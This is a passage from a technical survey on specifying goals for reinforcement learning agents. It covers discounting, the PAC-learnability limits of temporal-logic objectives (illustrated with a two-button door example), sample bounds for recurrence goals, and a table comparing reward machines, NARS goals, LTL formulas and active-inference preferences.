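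Setting γ to exactly 1 causes a different problem. In the original room with two actions, every correct entry in the Q-table would then be 1, including the entry for trying the locked door without the key, because the agent could still take the key later. An agent that always chose an action with the highest value could therefore try the locked door forever. Setting γ below 1 prevents this by giving lower values to actions that delay the reward.

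The designer could instead ask for the highest chance of success first and the shortest time second. This is another strict priority, so no single Markov reward ranks all policies correctly. In a finite environment, though, a γ close enough to 1 selects the right policy. A goal that ignores time can also fail to match what the designer wants. An agent that considers only its chance of success would choose a million-step route that always works over a 2-step route that works 99.9% of the time.

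### Goals with no deadline

Goals without a deadline are also harder to learn with a guarantee. The usual standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in which the designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must grow at most polynomially in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

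*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite histories, meets this standard in every environment only if its truth can be decided within some fixed number of steps. "The door opens within 100 steps" qualifies, but "the door eventually opens" and "the alarm never sounds" do not.

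The argument uses two buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other permanently jams it with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent does not know which button is which. If it always presses the opening button, the door eventually opens with certainty, and if it always presses the jamming button, the door never opens.

If the agent presses N times during training, the chance that it sees the door open or jam at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Until that happens, it can only guess, and a guess is wrong half the time. To find the right button with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

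N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this comes to 161 presses if p is 0.01, about 16,000 if p is 0.0001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The environment has the same few states and two actions in every case. No fixed number of samples is enough for every value of p.

Discounted reward avoids the problem because it makes rare events unimportant. With p = 0.0001 and γ = 0.9, always pressing the right button is worth only 0.001, so a wrong guess loses very little value. With a deadline of 100 steps, the right button succeeds about 1% of the time, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by about 0.01. With no deadline, a wrong guess lowers it from 1 to 0. More generally, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) explain in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that a small change in the transition probabilities has only a small effect on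 a discounted or finite-horizon objective, but can have a large effect on an infinite-horizon one.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms for learning from temporal formulas and found that the smaller they made p, the more samples the algorithms needed. So without knowing p, nobody can tell in advance how much training is enough, though a learner may still find the right policy eventually.

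### Restrictions that restore a guarantee

The simplest remedy is to add a deadline to the formula. A designer can also interpret the formula with discounting, though Perez and colleagues warn that this significantly changes its meaning. Some algorithms instead report the best error bound they can achieve in the time available, but that bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

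Another remedy is to give the learner some information about its environment. Perez and colleagues propose an algorithm that needs the *recurrence time* T. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has settled into a group of states that it will never leave and has visited each of them at least twice. The algorithm treats any action the agent has not tried often enough as if it led to success, which encourages the agent to try it. After enough tries, the algorithm uses the observed frequencies instead. With high probability, the final policy is within 6ε of the best one, and the number of samples is polynomial in the inputs if T is counted as one of them.

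The designer still has to know T or a limit on it. Perez and colleagues derive such a limit from the smallest nonzero transition probability, but it can be impractically large. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 600 billion steps.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, come close to settling how many samples are necessary for *recurrence* goals, such as visiting a charging station infinitely often. Their learner has a simulator that can try any action from any state. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples for each state and action is:

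1/p + B/ε²

B is an upper limit on the average time before a policy reaches the states it will keep revisiting, and p is a lower limit on certain nonzero transition probabilities. With B = 100 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 10,000. The first term adds 1,000 if p is 0.001, but 1,000,000 if p is 0.000001. Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better.

The corresponding result for average reward has no 1/p term. If a robot's patrol takes it past the charging station once in a million rounds, those visits hardly affect its average reward, but they satisfy "infinitely often" with certainty. For reaching a goal once, B/ε² samples are enough. In the example with two buttons, B equals 1/p, so a limit on B gives the learner the information it was missing.

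Wagner and colleagues also allow a second recurrence goal as a constraint, such as returning to the charging station with at least a given probability. At a junction between two places, an agent that always makes the same choice visits only one of them. One bit of memory recording the last place it visited lets it alternate and satisfy both goals. They prove that whenever such a problem has a solution, an agent can achieve the best result by choosing randomly at the start between two fixed policies with this bit.

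A robot that has to learn in the world without restarting rarely has a simulator of this kind. For this case, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) translate a class of temporal formulas into average reward. The class contains formulas that the agent can still satisfy whatever has happened so far, such as "keep visiting the key and the door forever". They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that a slightly weaker condition holds. This assumption rules out a door that jams for good, and means that the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 or 0.

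The automaton that tracks the formula can itself create states with no way back, so Kazemi and colleagues design their reward machine to prevent this. In their experiments, the method reliably found the best policies in continuing tasks, including some where earlier methods failed because of such states. A second version gives the formula strict priority by maximising an ordinary average reward only among the policies most likely to satisfy it. Their theorems guarantee that learning converges, but don't give the number of steps it takes.

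### The encodings compared

The table covers five ways to encode a task. The scalar reward column also applies to the learners inside Jason-RL and Soar. The NARS column assumes ONA's way of choosing actions together with Xu's anti-goals. "Preferred outcomes" refers to active inference.

| | Scalar Markov reward | Goals in NARS | Reward machine | Temporal formula | Preferred outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
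| Delay | Each step reduces the value by γ | Slows learning but has little lasting effect on the score | Each step reduces the value by γ | Has no effect unless the formula sets a deadline | No discount within a fixed number of steps |
| Size | Kept | Poorly represented by desire-values | Kept | Lost, since a history either satisfies the formula or does not | Kept as ratios of probabilities |
| Accumulation | Adds up rewards | Treats repeated success as evidence, not as a total | Adds up rewards | Can require a fixed number of successes, or infinitely many | Adds up over a fixed number of steps |
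| Avoidance | Negative reward, which enough gains can outweigh | Anti-goal, which enough goals can outweigh | Negative reward, or an end state without reward | "Never" condition | Low preferred probability |
| Order of steps | Only if the state records earlier steps | Follows from learned rules about what actions do | Recorded in the machine's state | Stated directly | Needs a separate preference for each step |
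| Risk | Maximises the average return | Combines the chance of success with the amount of evidence | Maximises the average, but can track a total up to a limit | Maximises the chance of success | Close to the average if β is large, distorted if β is small |
| Changing goals | A Q-learner starts again, while a model-based learner recalculates | Keeps its rules and needs only a new goal | Needs a new machine and new values, unless it trained for both tasks | Needs a new formula, machine and values | Keeps its model and needs only new preferences |
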